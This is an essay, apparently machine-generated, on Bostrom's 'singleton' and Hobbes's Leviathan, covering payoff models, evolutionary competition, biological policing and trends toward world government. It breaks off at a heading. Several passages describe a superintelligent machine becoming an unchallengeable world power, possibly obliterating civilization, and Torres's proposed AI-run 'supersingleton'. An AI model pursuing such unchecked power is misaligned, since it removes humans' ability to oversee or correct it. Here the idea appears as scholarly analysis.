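# The singleton and global surveillance as a technologically enforced Leviathan

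## What is a singleton, and what does it share with Hobbes's Leviathan?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any challenge to itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton could be a world republic, a global dictatorship, or a machine that enforces a few rules. The opposite is a multipolar world, like today's, which has several independent powers at the highest level.

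The idea interests people who fear that some technologies may become too dangerous, or competition between states and companies too reckless, for independent powers to manage. The proposed remedy resembles one from 1651, when the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people can escape violence among themselves only by setting up a single power that they all fear, which he named Leviathan. A few modern writers extend his argument to the whole world, with surveillance and perhaps artificial intelligence (AI) replacing Hobbes's magistrates and soldiers. Critics reply that such a power could become a tyranny with nobody left to end it.

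### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. A man who has planted a field or built a house must expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger from others.

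This leads to what Hobbes calls diffidence, or distrust, which makes it reasonable to strike first. He calls this "anticipation", meaning mastering other people by force or trickery until no power remains that is great enough to be a danger. Hobbes assumes that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake. The rest need not be aggressive by temperament and would gladly live "within modest bounds", but they could not hold out for long by defence alone, so they expand too. Glory is his third cause of quarrel, beside competition and distrust, and it makes men fight over a word or a smile. Toronto Metropolitan University's old-spelling edition of *Part I* summarizes the middle of the argument in two headings, "From Equality Proceeds Diffidence" and "From Diffidence Warre".

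Hobbes uses "war" to mean a known readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting, that lasts as long as nobody has any assurance of peace. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. In this condition nobody can count on keeping what he makes, so farming, building and trade stop, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". As evidence, Hobbes cites his readers' habit of locking their doors, the way peaceful countries sink into civil war, and the peoples of America, who he believes live without government.

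That last item is weak, and the famous list of missing arts may be partly rhetoric. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, cites Hoekstra, who traces the list to a stock exaggeration from the century after Columbus. Sætra adds that Hobbes allowed for families, alliances and some binding promises in the state of nature, such as a captive's promise to pay a ransom, so cooperation there is possible but precarious. On this reading, the state of nature is milder than usually supposed, and more situations qualify as one, possibly including the relations between states.

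Hobbes argues that it is rational to seek peace, and that a man should therefore lay down his right to do as he likes, provided others do the same. If he disarms alone, he makes himself prey. Mutual promises are not enough because, as Hobbes writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also rejects less drastic solutions. A small band gives no security, since a few extra men on the other side decide the fight. An alliance for one war falls apart after the victory. Bees and ants manage without a ruler because their private and common good coincide, but people compare themselves with one another and each thinks himself fitter to govern.

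In Hobbes's account, people create a sovereign by making a covenant with one another. Each person gives up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. Hobbes calls this sovereign a "mortal god". Its subjects give it so much power that terror of it keeps the peace at home and organises defence against enemies abroad. Hobbes says a commonwealth can also arise by conquest, when the defeated submit in return for their lives.

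### The collective action problem, with numbers

Later theorists restated part of this argument as a collective action problem, in which each actor does best by an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, can each keep the peace or attack. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
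|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both attack and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back.

If a sovereign takes 3 points from anyone who attacks, attacking a peaceful neighbour yields 2 instead of 5, and joining a mutual fight yields −2 instead of 1. Keeping the peace is now better in both cases, and neither neighbour has had to become kinder or more trusting. Any penalty above 2 has this effect. A penalty of 1.5 would deter a neighbour who expects a fight but not one who expects peace, because attacking a peaceful neighbour would still yield 3.5, more than keeping the peace does.

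The penalty also has to be likely. If the sovereign catches only half of all attackers, the punishment must take away more than 4 points for the expected loss to exceed 2. If he catches one in ten, it must take away more than 20. Someone who does not mind punishment at all cannot be deterred this way and can only be stopped beforehand.

The table leaves out the people in Hobbes who want only to be left alone. For them peace might be worth 5 and a successful attack only 3, with the other two payoffs unchanged. Such a person has no reason to attack a neighbour who is sure to be peaceful, and keeps the peace as long as the chance of that is better than one in three. But if being caught undefended means losing 10 points instead of scoring 0, the required confidence rises to about 85 per cent, and quite a small doubt is enough to make a peaceful person strike first. The sovereign helps these people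 mainly by assuring them that others will hold back. Sætra fairly warns that formal models of this kind can leave out things Hobbes plainly allowed, such as talk, coalitions and contracts, but they do isolate what an enforcer adds.

### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

The same logic seems to apply between states, as Hobbes noticed. He wrote that kings are always in the "posture of gladiators", pointing weapons at and watching one another, with forts, garrisons, frontier guns and spies. In chapter 30 he adds that the law between nations is the law of nature, and that sovereigns answer to no court except conscience. Yet he never proposed a sovereign over the sovereigns. His reason was that kings protect the industry of their subjects, so their rivalry does not produce the misery that comes with the liberty of individuals. For example, a farmer behind a guarded frontier can still expect to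 harvest what he sows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) identifies this as the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary, and notes that Hobbes thought leagues between commonwealths lawful and useful as long as they lasted. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre went further and applied the social contract to the princes of Europe, who were to form a permanent congress and jointly wage war on any member that defied it. Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational but thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for ages. Kant, in 1795, preferred a federation of free republics to a universal monarchy, which he expected to end in "the graveyard of freedom".

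Sætra takes Hobbes's premises further than Hobbes did, arguing that if a state has value only because it keeps individuals safe, then nothing in the theory favours many states over a single one that would keep them safer. The usual objection is that states differ from persons because they are less equal in power and cannot be killed in their sleep. Sætra answers that nuclear weapons do expose whole states to sudden destruction. He also cites the international relations theorist Hedley Bull's remark that Hobbes gives no good reason to resist a world government established by conquest. Sætra concedes, however, that conquest in a heavily armed world would probably increase the danger of large wars, while agreement among states looks very unlikely in the short term.

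### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as having the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. He leaves open how it makes decisions and whether it is good or bad.

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security and leaving everything else alone. Any singleton could contain great internal variety, much as a liberal state does. But nothing guarantees that it would keep anyone alive. *Singleton*, the LessWrong wiki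 entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, points out that a singleton might obliterate civilization on coming to power.

Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and he counts these people and their common values together as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a single moral code spreads across the world because it requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have joined and can check on one another, people do better by joining than by staying outside. In the payoff table, the most that anyone gains by attacking is 2 points. If an outsider whom everyone shuns loses 4 points, and proportionately less when fewer people do the shunning, the code holds once more than half the population follows it.

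A singleton is therefore a much broader category than a world government, which is one possible form of it. A world government can also fail to be a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies within reach. A federation whose members kept armies able to defeat it would fail for the same reason, as would a hegemon, the dominant state in a system of several. A hegemon may set the terms of trade and win most of its wars, but it lacks the first of the two powers as long as other states can arm against it, ally against it or outgrow it.

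### Where the comparison with Leviathan holds and where it breaks

On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and those that do so by enforcement closely resemble Hobbes's Leviathan. One agency penalizes defection, which changes everyone's best choice and ends a contest that nobody could leave on their own. A less comforting parallel is that the singleton's first power almost exactly matches what Hobbes calls anticipation, the mastering of others until no remaining power is a threat. A singleton could therefore be either the covenant that ends a race or the party that wins it. Singletons without a ruler fit Hobbes less well. A world of shared values, for example, has changed what people want, which Hobbes thought human beings could not do.

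Hobbes's Leviathan has neighbouring states, and much of its purpose is defence against them, whereas a singleton by definition has no rival that could overthrow it. Neighbouring states also give subjects somewhere to go. In chapter 21, Hobbes says that a banished man is no longer a subject, and that whoever enters another dominion comes under its laws. If a singleton controlled all reachable territory, its subjects would have no other dominion to enter.

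Leviathan is also made of people, who supply its strength, and Hobbes lets them withhold some of it. A man may disobey an order to kill himself or to incriminate himself without a pardon, and a soldier may in many cases refuse to fight, for instance by finding a capable substitute. Nobody may resist the sovereign in defence of someone else. But subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and Hobbes expected sovereigns to fall, through foreign war or "intestine discord". In chapter 29 he writes that nothing mortals make can be immortal, although a well-designed commonwealth might at least avoid collapse from within. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge from emerging. If machines did the enforcing, it would not depend on soldiers' willingness to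 fight.

### Torres and the failing referee

Hobbes stopped at the state because he thought it protects its people well enough. Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, argues in Nautilus that this is ceasing to be true. In the social contract as Torres presents it, people give up some freedom and the state acts as a referee who settles disputes, punishes violence and enforces agreements. The state can do this only if it can reach offenders. Torres borrows a case from the legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, in which a man tricked women and girls into installing spyware and then blackmailed them. He lived in California, and the FBI caught him. He might have gone free if he had worked from a country without the means or the will to pursue him.

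Blackmail does not bring down states, so the argument depends on attackers gaining the same reach for killing. Torres takes the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney and measures the trend by the ratio of killers to killed. The main example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a one-inch drone carrying a gram or two of explosive. About three million would fit in one lorry, so three lorries could release roughly ten million over New York. If a tenth found their targets, three people would have killed a million. The calculation is hypothetical and assumes that nobody notices the order for the drones, the lorries or the launch. It is meant to show that attackers would no longer need an army, whose soldiers might reveal the plan or refuse to carry it out.

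If Torres is right, Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth now holds in a stronger form, because the weakest could kill thousands of strangers from another continent, where the victims' sovereign has no power. Hobbes held that a state loses its claim to its subjects' obedience when it cannot protect them. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) concludes that heavier state surveillance will not be enough, because the spread of offensive power also erodes states' capacity to enforce the law. Torres argues that the only plausible way out is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, under a new social contract made after machines have overtaken human intelligence.

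The claim that states are failing to protect people from one another is easier to accept than the claim that a singleton is the remedy, because treaties, shared policing or better defences could also improve protection. Torres grants in Nautilus that government by algorithm is a "fantastical proposal", and that AI already causes many problems in ordinary courts. Torres also allows that new technology may empower individuals less than expected, or that defence may keep ahead of attack, in which case states could continue to keep the peace as Hobbes wanted.

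## Why might anyone want to end competition at the global level?

Hobbes and Torres want a sovereign because people may otherwise kill one another. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives an argument for a singleton that does not depend on violence. He argues that ordinary competition, if it continues long enough, could eliminate everything people care about, even while wealth and technology keep growing.

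He begins with the opposite belief, that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will go on leading somewhere good. He calls this the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Panglossians point out that life on Earth has gone from simple replicators to creatures that think and feel, and that in the last few centuries people have gained longer lives, more knowledge and better institutions.

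Bostrom's first objection is that past success may have been luck. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before any observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining 0.1 per cent and look back on an unbroken run of progress. They would see the same record whether life's chances were good or terrible, so the record is no evidence that the chances were good. His second objection, which takes up the rest of the paper, is that progress may not continue even if it was inevitable until now. He claims only that nobody has strong grounds for ruling out a bad outcome.

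### The outsourcers and the drudges

In Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to scan a brain in fine detail and run it as software. Some of these "uploads" make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate single mental abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that rents a first-rate arithmetic module gets more done than one that does its own arithmetic, so competitive uploads hand over more and more of their thinking, eventually including decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and over time the others displace them.

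Competition may leave a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one in a brain.

The scenario depends on mental modules working well when separated and recombined, and Bostrom concedes that this may prove almost completely unworkable. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit the part that makes decisions. The most efficient unit could then still look roughly like a human mind. The scenario also depends on efficient work being possible without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it is.

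In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious, but the most competitive of them do nothing but intense, dull, repetitive work. People now enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If these tastes stop helping, competition may remove them.

### Why the present is a poor guide

People today have more leisure and comfort than ever, although competition has been going on all along. Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires no longer match what would spread their genes. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any man does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expects that if technology and society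 stood still for long enough, people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control, or cultures favouring large families would take over. He mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Human biology helps keep population growth slow, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. If, for example, one upload and its copies doubled in number every ten days, there would be nearly 100 billion of them after a year, and no economy could keep up. Even expanding through space at the speed of light would not help for long, because it would add resources only at a rate roughly proportional to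 the square of the elapsed time, while the population grew exponentially. Incomes would fall until hardly anyone could afford another copy.

Disequilibrium does not explain everything that looks useless. People danced and joked long before birth control, and peacocks grow extravagant tails. The usual explanation is that extravagant displays are reliable signals of quality, since only a healthy peacock can grow such a tail. Play and art might therefore survive among advanced minds as proof of quality. Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads do not need. Advanced minds might also have more efficient ways to prove their quality, just as a bank trusts an account statement more than a Rolex as proof of wealth. And extravagant displays are not always worth having. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest,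 for example, rival chiefs held ceremonies in which they destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

### Why restraint by some is not enough

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep interests outside work. He argues that a society can protect them only by preventing more competitive kinds of agent from appearing or by changing the fitness function, the conditions that determine which kinds multiply.

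He rejects the first option as a main strategy. Software can check its copies for errors, so random mutation is easy to prevent. But new dispositions also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and a society that prevented all of this would be what he calls a "fossilized world". In any case, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up their leisure if they could.

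The remaining option is to change the fitness function. A government could ban outsourcing, but Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most productive. Unconscious machines could stay as long as they did not reduce the resources available to everyone else, and some would increase those resources.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough to preserve the eudaemonic life, even if people who value it can pay for it themselves. The more productive agents might rob the others, by force or by influencing legislation. Over many generations, more agents might lose the original population's values than acquire them. Finally, funding a distant future with happy people in it is a collective action problem, because a million people may all want it but no single contribution makes much difference.

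A single country could levy the tax without a singleton, but Bostrom argues that selection would then "reemerge at a higher level", among countries instead of individuals. A country that taxes its most productive activity grows more slowly than a neighbour that does not, and in the long run it becomes marginal, disappears or abandons the policy. It may abandon the policy early if it foresees this. A singleton has no competitors, so it can survive even if it is less productive than it could be.

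Suppose that unrestrained actors own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and that their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. The ratio of their wealth to the rest starts at 1 to 99, so it must grow 99-fold to reach equality, which takes ln(99) ÷ 0.01, or about 460 years. Their share is still below 3 per cent after a century, but it reaches 99 per cent after 920 years.

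A levy that takes one percentage point off their growth cancels the advantage, and their share stays at 1 per cent for as long as everyone pays. If one unrestrained actor in a hundred escapes the levy, the evaders begin with 0.01 per cent of the world's wealth and reach half of it after about 920 years, so a levy with 99 per cent compliance only doubles the time. The shift would be faster among uploads. If one population doubled every ten days and another every eleven, the faster one would go from 1 per cent to half in two years.

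The example assumes a constant gap in growth, but such gaps rarely last for centuries because those who are behind copy those who are ahead. Copying would not help Bostrom's eudaemonic agents much, though, since they would have to give up their restraint to do it.

A more serious objection is that the restrained actors could survive even as their share fell. If they grew by 2 per cent a year, they would be thousands of times richer after 460 years, even if they then owned only half of everything. Bostrom recognises this, but he doubts that they could keep their property for ever. Even if they survived, he would count the outcome as a disaster, because the others would have taken resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares less about unrealised potential may find it tolerable.

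Bostrom also admits that eudaemonic agents might not lose a struggle over resources. Eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents would probably not form opposing camps, and advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning coalition on good terms and be safe afterwards. He notes that such a coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route. The argument for ending competition is weaker where defence is easy, because a society that cannot be conquered can safely fall behind. Bostrom says he does not know that the bad scenarios are the default, and he warns that a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

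### Policing in cells and beehives

Biologists study a similar problem in living things. Genes share a genome, cells share a body and bees share a hive. The members of each group compete, yet the group usually holds together. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has built mathematical models of how this happens. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), he asks why parasites did not destroy the first cells by taking the benefits of the group and contributing nothing. Part of his answer is policing, in which members spend their own resources on suppressing competition within the group.

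Hobbes used bees as an example of animals that manage without a ruler. He was right, but they do so partly by policing one another. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and other workers find and remove these eggs. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) explains this by relatedness. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and to her sisters' sons it is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. With one mate, the second figure is 3/4, so the worker does better if her sisters reproduce. But honeybee queens mate many times, and with ten mates the figure is only 0.3, so the worker does better by removing her sisters' eggs.

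Frank's more general model gives the fitness of one member of a group as

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Here a is how much the member invests in policing, z is how hard it competes for the group's resources, and ā and z̄ are the group's averages. The constants c and d set how much policing and competing take from the member, and the first bracket is what it has left. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing leads the group to divide part of these equally, and the rest goes to those who compete hardest. The third is the success of the whole group, which falls as unpoliced competition rises.

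Suppose that competing costs nothing (d = 0) and that nobody polices yet. The members then evolve to compete at a level of 1 − r, where r is a member's relatedness to its group, itself included, and everyone's fitness drops to r. Frank finds that policing can spread from zero, if mutations have small effects, when

r < 1 − c

For each unit of policing, the first member to police loses a fraction c of its fitness r, or cr. The group's success improves by 1 − r, and a fraction r of that benefit returns to the policing member and its relatives, so they gain r(1 − r). The gain exceeds the loss when c is less than 1 − r.

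When members are unrelated, r is 1/n, where n is now the size of the group. Ten strangers have an r of 0.1, compete at a level of 0.9 and end up with a fitness of 0.1 each. Policing can spread among them at any cost below 0.9, and if they all policed fully at a cost of 0.3, each would have a fitness of 0.7. A group of close relatives with an r of 0.8 already restrains itself and has a fitness of 0.8, so policing can spread only if it costs less than 0.2. The model supports Hobbes's claim that those who have least in common gain most from enforcement.

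The model gives weaker support for a single enforcer, because any member can police. But Frank finds that when some members are stronger, even small differences in strength lead them to do most of the policing, which burdens them relatively less. This is a little closer to a Leviathan, although it still describes several strong members in many groups.

A singleton differs from all these cases because it has no rivals. In Frank's equation, the third bracket favours policing only because some groups do better than others. If the whole world were one group, that bracket would be the same for everybody and could not give one member an advantage over another. A member that policed would lower its own fitness relative to the others, so natural selection would remove policing. People can create an enforcer on purpose, as Hobbes's subjects do, without relying on selection, but selection would not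 then improve it.

A tumour usually dies with its host, so its cells have no long-term future, but they still multiply because competition among cells is much faster than competition among bodies. Humans get cancer about as often as mice, although they have many more cell divisions in which something can go wrong. Frank describes the biologist Leonard Nunney's suggestion that larger and longer-lived animals evolved stronger controls against cancer because, over many generations, animals with weak controls left fewer descendants. A singleton would have to get its controls right without this kind of selection among earlier singletons. The lack of rivals that, in Bostrom's view, lets a singleton protect the things people value also means that no better-run competitor could replace it if it went wrong.

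Human societies face the same difficulty with global problems. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) propose in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that long-term human evolution has favoured larger groups that exploit their environment more heavily. They think that protecting the biosphere will probably require global legal and technical systems, and that the process that made human groups so successful may hinder this.

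### A race through space

Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson for an example of competition that no authority could restrain. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who travel from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards stars that nobody has reached. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so the first to arrive takes everything. He also assumes that colonists differ enough in their values for selection to work on them.

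Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and one in A survives the journey. The colony then founds N/A new colonies on average. If this number were above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could accept fewer descendants in return for more speed, and they would pull ahead. The colonists at the front are therefore those who travel as fast as possible while keeping N/A at 1. A colony there that launches 1,000 seeds loses 999 of them on average. Colonists who pause to build something lasting fall behind, and others take the places ahead. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which uses up the easy fuel and moves on.

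A patient civilisation might avoid most of this loss. It could send out probes that spread as fast as any others but begin to build good lives only when no empty stars remain within reach. The extra instructions would take up very little of a probe's memory and would hardly slow it down. This plan would work only if the probes' goals survived being copied an immense number of times and the settled systems could be defended. It also could not recover what the race had already used up.

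Ten years later, Hanson (2008) considered in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* whether anyone could stop such a race. He accepts that a strong and stable central government could set the pace of colonisation if it kept all colonists to nearly the same goals from the moment competitive colonisation became possible. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, richer and better-equipped forces can overtake any deviant colonists. Once that growth slows, colonists who leave fast enough are beyond both threats and rewards. Hanson gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants a million years from now. He expects life on the frontier to be as hard as that of most wild animals and most people in history, but he thinks colonists could still find value and happiness in it, which is a less bleak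 view than Bostrom might take.

### Farming, and what competition has been good for

Competition may already have changed human life in a way that nobody chose. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one had chosen it. The evidence is inconclusive, and Assadi presents this account only as a plausible reading of it.

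The example can also support keeping competition. If the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 years ago had had a singleton, it might well have banned farming, for good reasons and to the benefit of several hundred generations. There would then have been no cities, writing or modern medicine, and the people making the decision could not have known this. Under competition, people try many ways of living at once and the more productive ones spread, which can reveal errors that a single authority would not notice or admit. Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow experiments and step in later if one turned out badly. That works if it can recognise a bad result, which would have been hard for the hunter-gatherers' rulers because the first results of farming were bad.

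Assadi worries about competition that nobody set up and nobody can stop, not about all competition. Firms compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules that people made for a purpose, which is compatible with a chosen future. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defence might each prevent the dangerous kind.

Modern societies also keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it might help them grow faster. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available. This is good evidence that competition today is weak enough to leave societies some choice.

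Assadi gives two reasons why that room may shrink. First, most of the world now lives well above subsistence, but if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth might then bring it back down. Second, technology has been changing too fast for any one set of institutions to displace the others, but if technical progress slows, the fittest set may have time to do so. Both arguments concern the very long run, and they give no reason to set up a world authority soon.

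### Selection among AI systems

AI could shorten that timescale. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) deals with AI systems that help design their successors, so that the traits of later systems depend partly on which earlier ones left the most descendants. For now, people decide which systems receive computing power and therefore control the fitness function. They already have the control that Bostrom wanted a singleton to have, but they do not exercise it together. If a company gives its computing power to the safest system while its rivals give theirs to the most profitable, it is in the same position as Bostrom's country with the eudaemonic tax.

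*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives some reason to think this pressure would be real. In its model, behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI system's immediate reproduction, though it may leave humans better able to support AI later. Selection does not necessarily favour such behaviour just because both sides would gain, and under some conditions it favours none of it.

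A world authority may not be the only thing that could help. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that selection can favour rules that enforce cooperation even where nobody is in charge. Its example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of treating a partner as they treated you last time, which spreads because it benefits those who use it and requires them to remember only one encounter. Frank observes, however, that reciprocity often makes sense only between two parties. A developer who responds to one rival's recklessness by being reckless too also harms all the developers who were being careful.

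## How could a singleton form, and how likely is it?

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. He sets no date and does not calculate a probability. His reasons are that political units have been growing for thousands of years, that better surveillance, lie detection and AI would make a single authority easier to run, and that one agency might get far enough ahead in some technology to stop everyone else from catching up.

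Read strictly, the hypothesis may be trivially false. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent every threat to itself, and Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that no agency could prevent the end of the universe. The objection doesn't apply if "threats" means challenges from other agents, as Bostrom seems to intend.

### From half a million villages to 193 states

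In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, when most were villages, and has since fallen to 193. He thought this trend would lead to the political unification of the world.

Carneiro attributes the rise of early states to war in places where the losers could not escape. He had worked among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in an independent village of about 145 people. By his account their farming was more productive than that of the Inca, who ruled some ten million, so good harvests alone cannot create a state. Villages fought one another in both regions. In Amazonia the losers could move and clear another patch of forest. On the coast of Peru, the fertile valleys lay between desert, mountains and sea, and once they had filled up, the losers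 had to stay and submit. Villages merged into chiefdoms this way, and chiefdoms into kingdoms. Carneiro found similar barriers around the early states on the Nile, the Indus and the Tigris and Euphrates.

The number of political units fell from half a million to 193 in 3,500 years, halving about every 310 years. At that pace it would reach one around the year 4350. Carneiro's earlier estimate of 600,000 units in 1000 BC and about 200 in 1978 gives a date around 3950. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a chapter in a 2024 book, uses an "effective number" of states, which accounts for their differences in size. If that trend continues, there would be a single state around 3700 if size is measured by area, or around 5000 if it is measured by population. Including the growth of the largest states gives a combined date of 4600. The chapter describes these dates as projections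 rather than predictions, because the number and size of states have often changed drastically within a hundred years.

Recent history has gone the other way. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Some of the newcomers already existed in 1945, but most emerged from the break-up of empires, including the Soviet Union. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* suggests that decolonization has only masked the longer trend, and notes that each leading state has been larger than the last, from the Dutch Republic to Britain to the United States. This may be right, but states have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, so a forecast about a world with such weapons should probably give the decades since then more weight than the Bronze Age.

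The number of independent states can also fall but settle above one, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. China has tended towards unity, while Europe has stayed divided for most of its history. Jared Diamond attributed the difference to Europe's broken terrain, and Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues studied the question in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2020), using a model with detailed maps of terrain and farmland. Assadi adds that life has also developed towards larger units, from single cells to animals to ant colonies, yet no organism has ever absorbed all the others.

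### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues, without relying on extrapolation, that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable. He thinks people and groups want recognition, meaning that others treat them as having rights and may not kill them at will. States with no power above them also fear one another and compete in weapons, so war becomes more destructive over time. Eventually war does too much damage to be a worthwhile way to win recognition.

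In the first of Wendt's five stages, states grant one another no rights, and they either conquer their neighbours or exhaust themselves. In the second, they accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, until their citizens object to dying in them. In the third, they give up war but have no protection against a state that breaks the rules, so in the fourth they promise to defend one another. A sovereign state may still withdraw from that promise and rearm, so in the fifth they transfer the right to use force to a common authority. Wendt expects the great powers to resist longest, but to give in as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and groups that can then threaten them.

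Wendt guesses that this will take "100–200(?) years", though in his January 2003 draft he guessed that it would happen within 100 years. He says that his argument doesn't depend on the date, which makes it hard to test. He also allows for long setbacks and claims only that later progress will eventually more than make up for each one, so no war or break-up in our lifetimes could count against his argument. He proposes looking at the consolidation of states so far, at how existing states formed and at computer simulations, but he admits that none of this would be decisive.

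Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little apart from death is beyond human choice, and complained that talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions that could make a world state possible. Instability alone does not show where a system will end up, since states could alternate forever between limited war and collective defence.

Even if Wendt is right, the result might not be a singleton, because his world state could keep national armies that might be strong enough to overthrow it. It also wouldn't need a single leader, and he says a completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify as a world state.

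### Union after a catastrophe

Bostrom suggests that support for a singleton could grow if global problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. Both the League of Nations and the United Nations came out of world wars. The catastrophe would have to be bad enough to change minds but leave governments able to negotiate, and the new body would need the means to enforce its decisions, which existing bodies mostly lack. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can give or withhold help with civil nuclear power but cannot use force against countries.

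Assadi thinks union could also come from a movement nobody expects. Someone in AD 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines, but not Islam, which did not exist yet.

Communities have rarely united peacefully. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) agrees with Carneiro that rule over several communities has mostly begun with conquest or the threat of it, but notes that communities have sometimes united because a neighbour threatened to subjugate them. The world as a whole has no neighbour, so some other shared danger would have to prompt it to unite in this way.

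Hobbes explains why people should obey an existing sovereign, but Wendt also points out that parties who distrust each other must first create one, and anyone who disarms before then takes a risk. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

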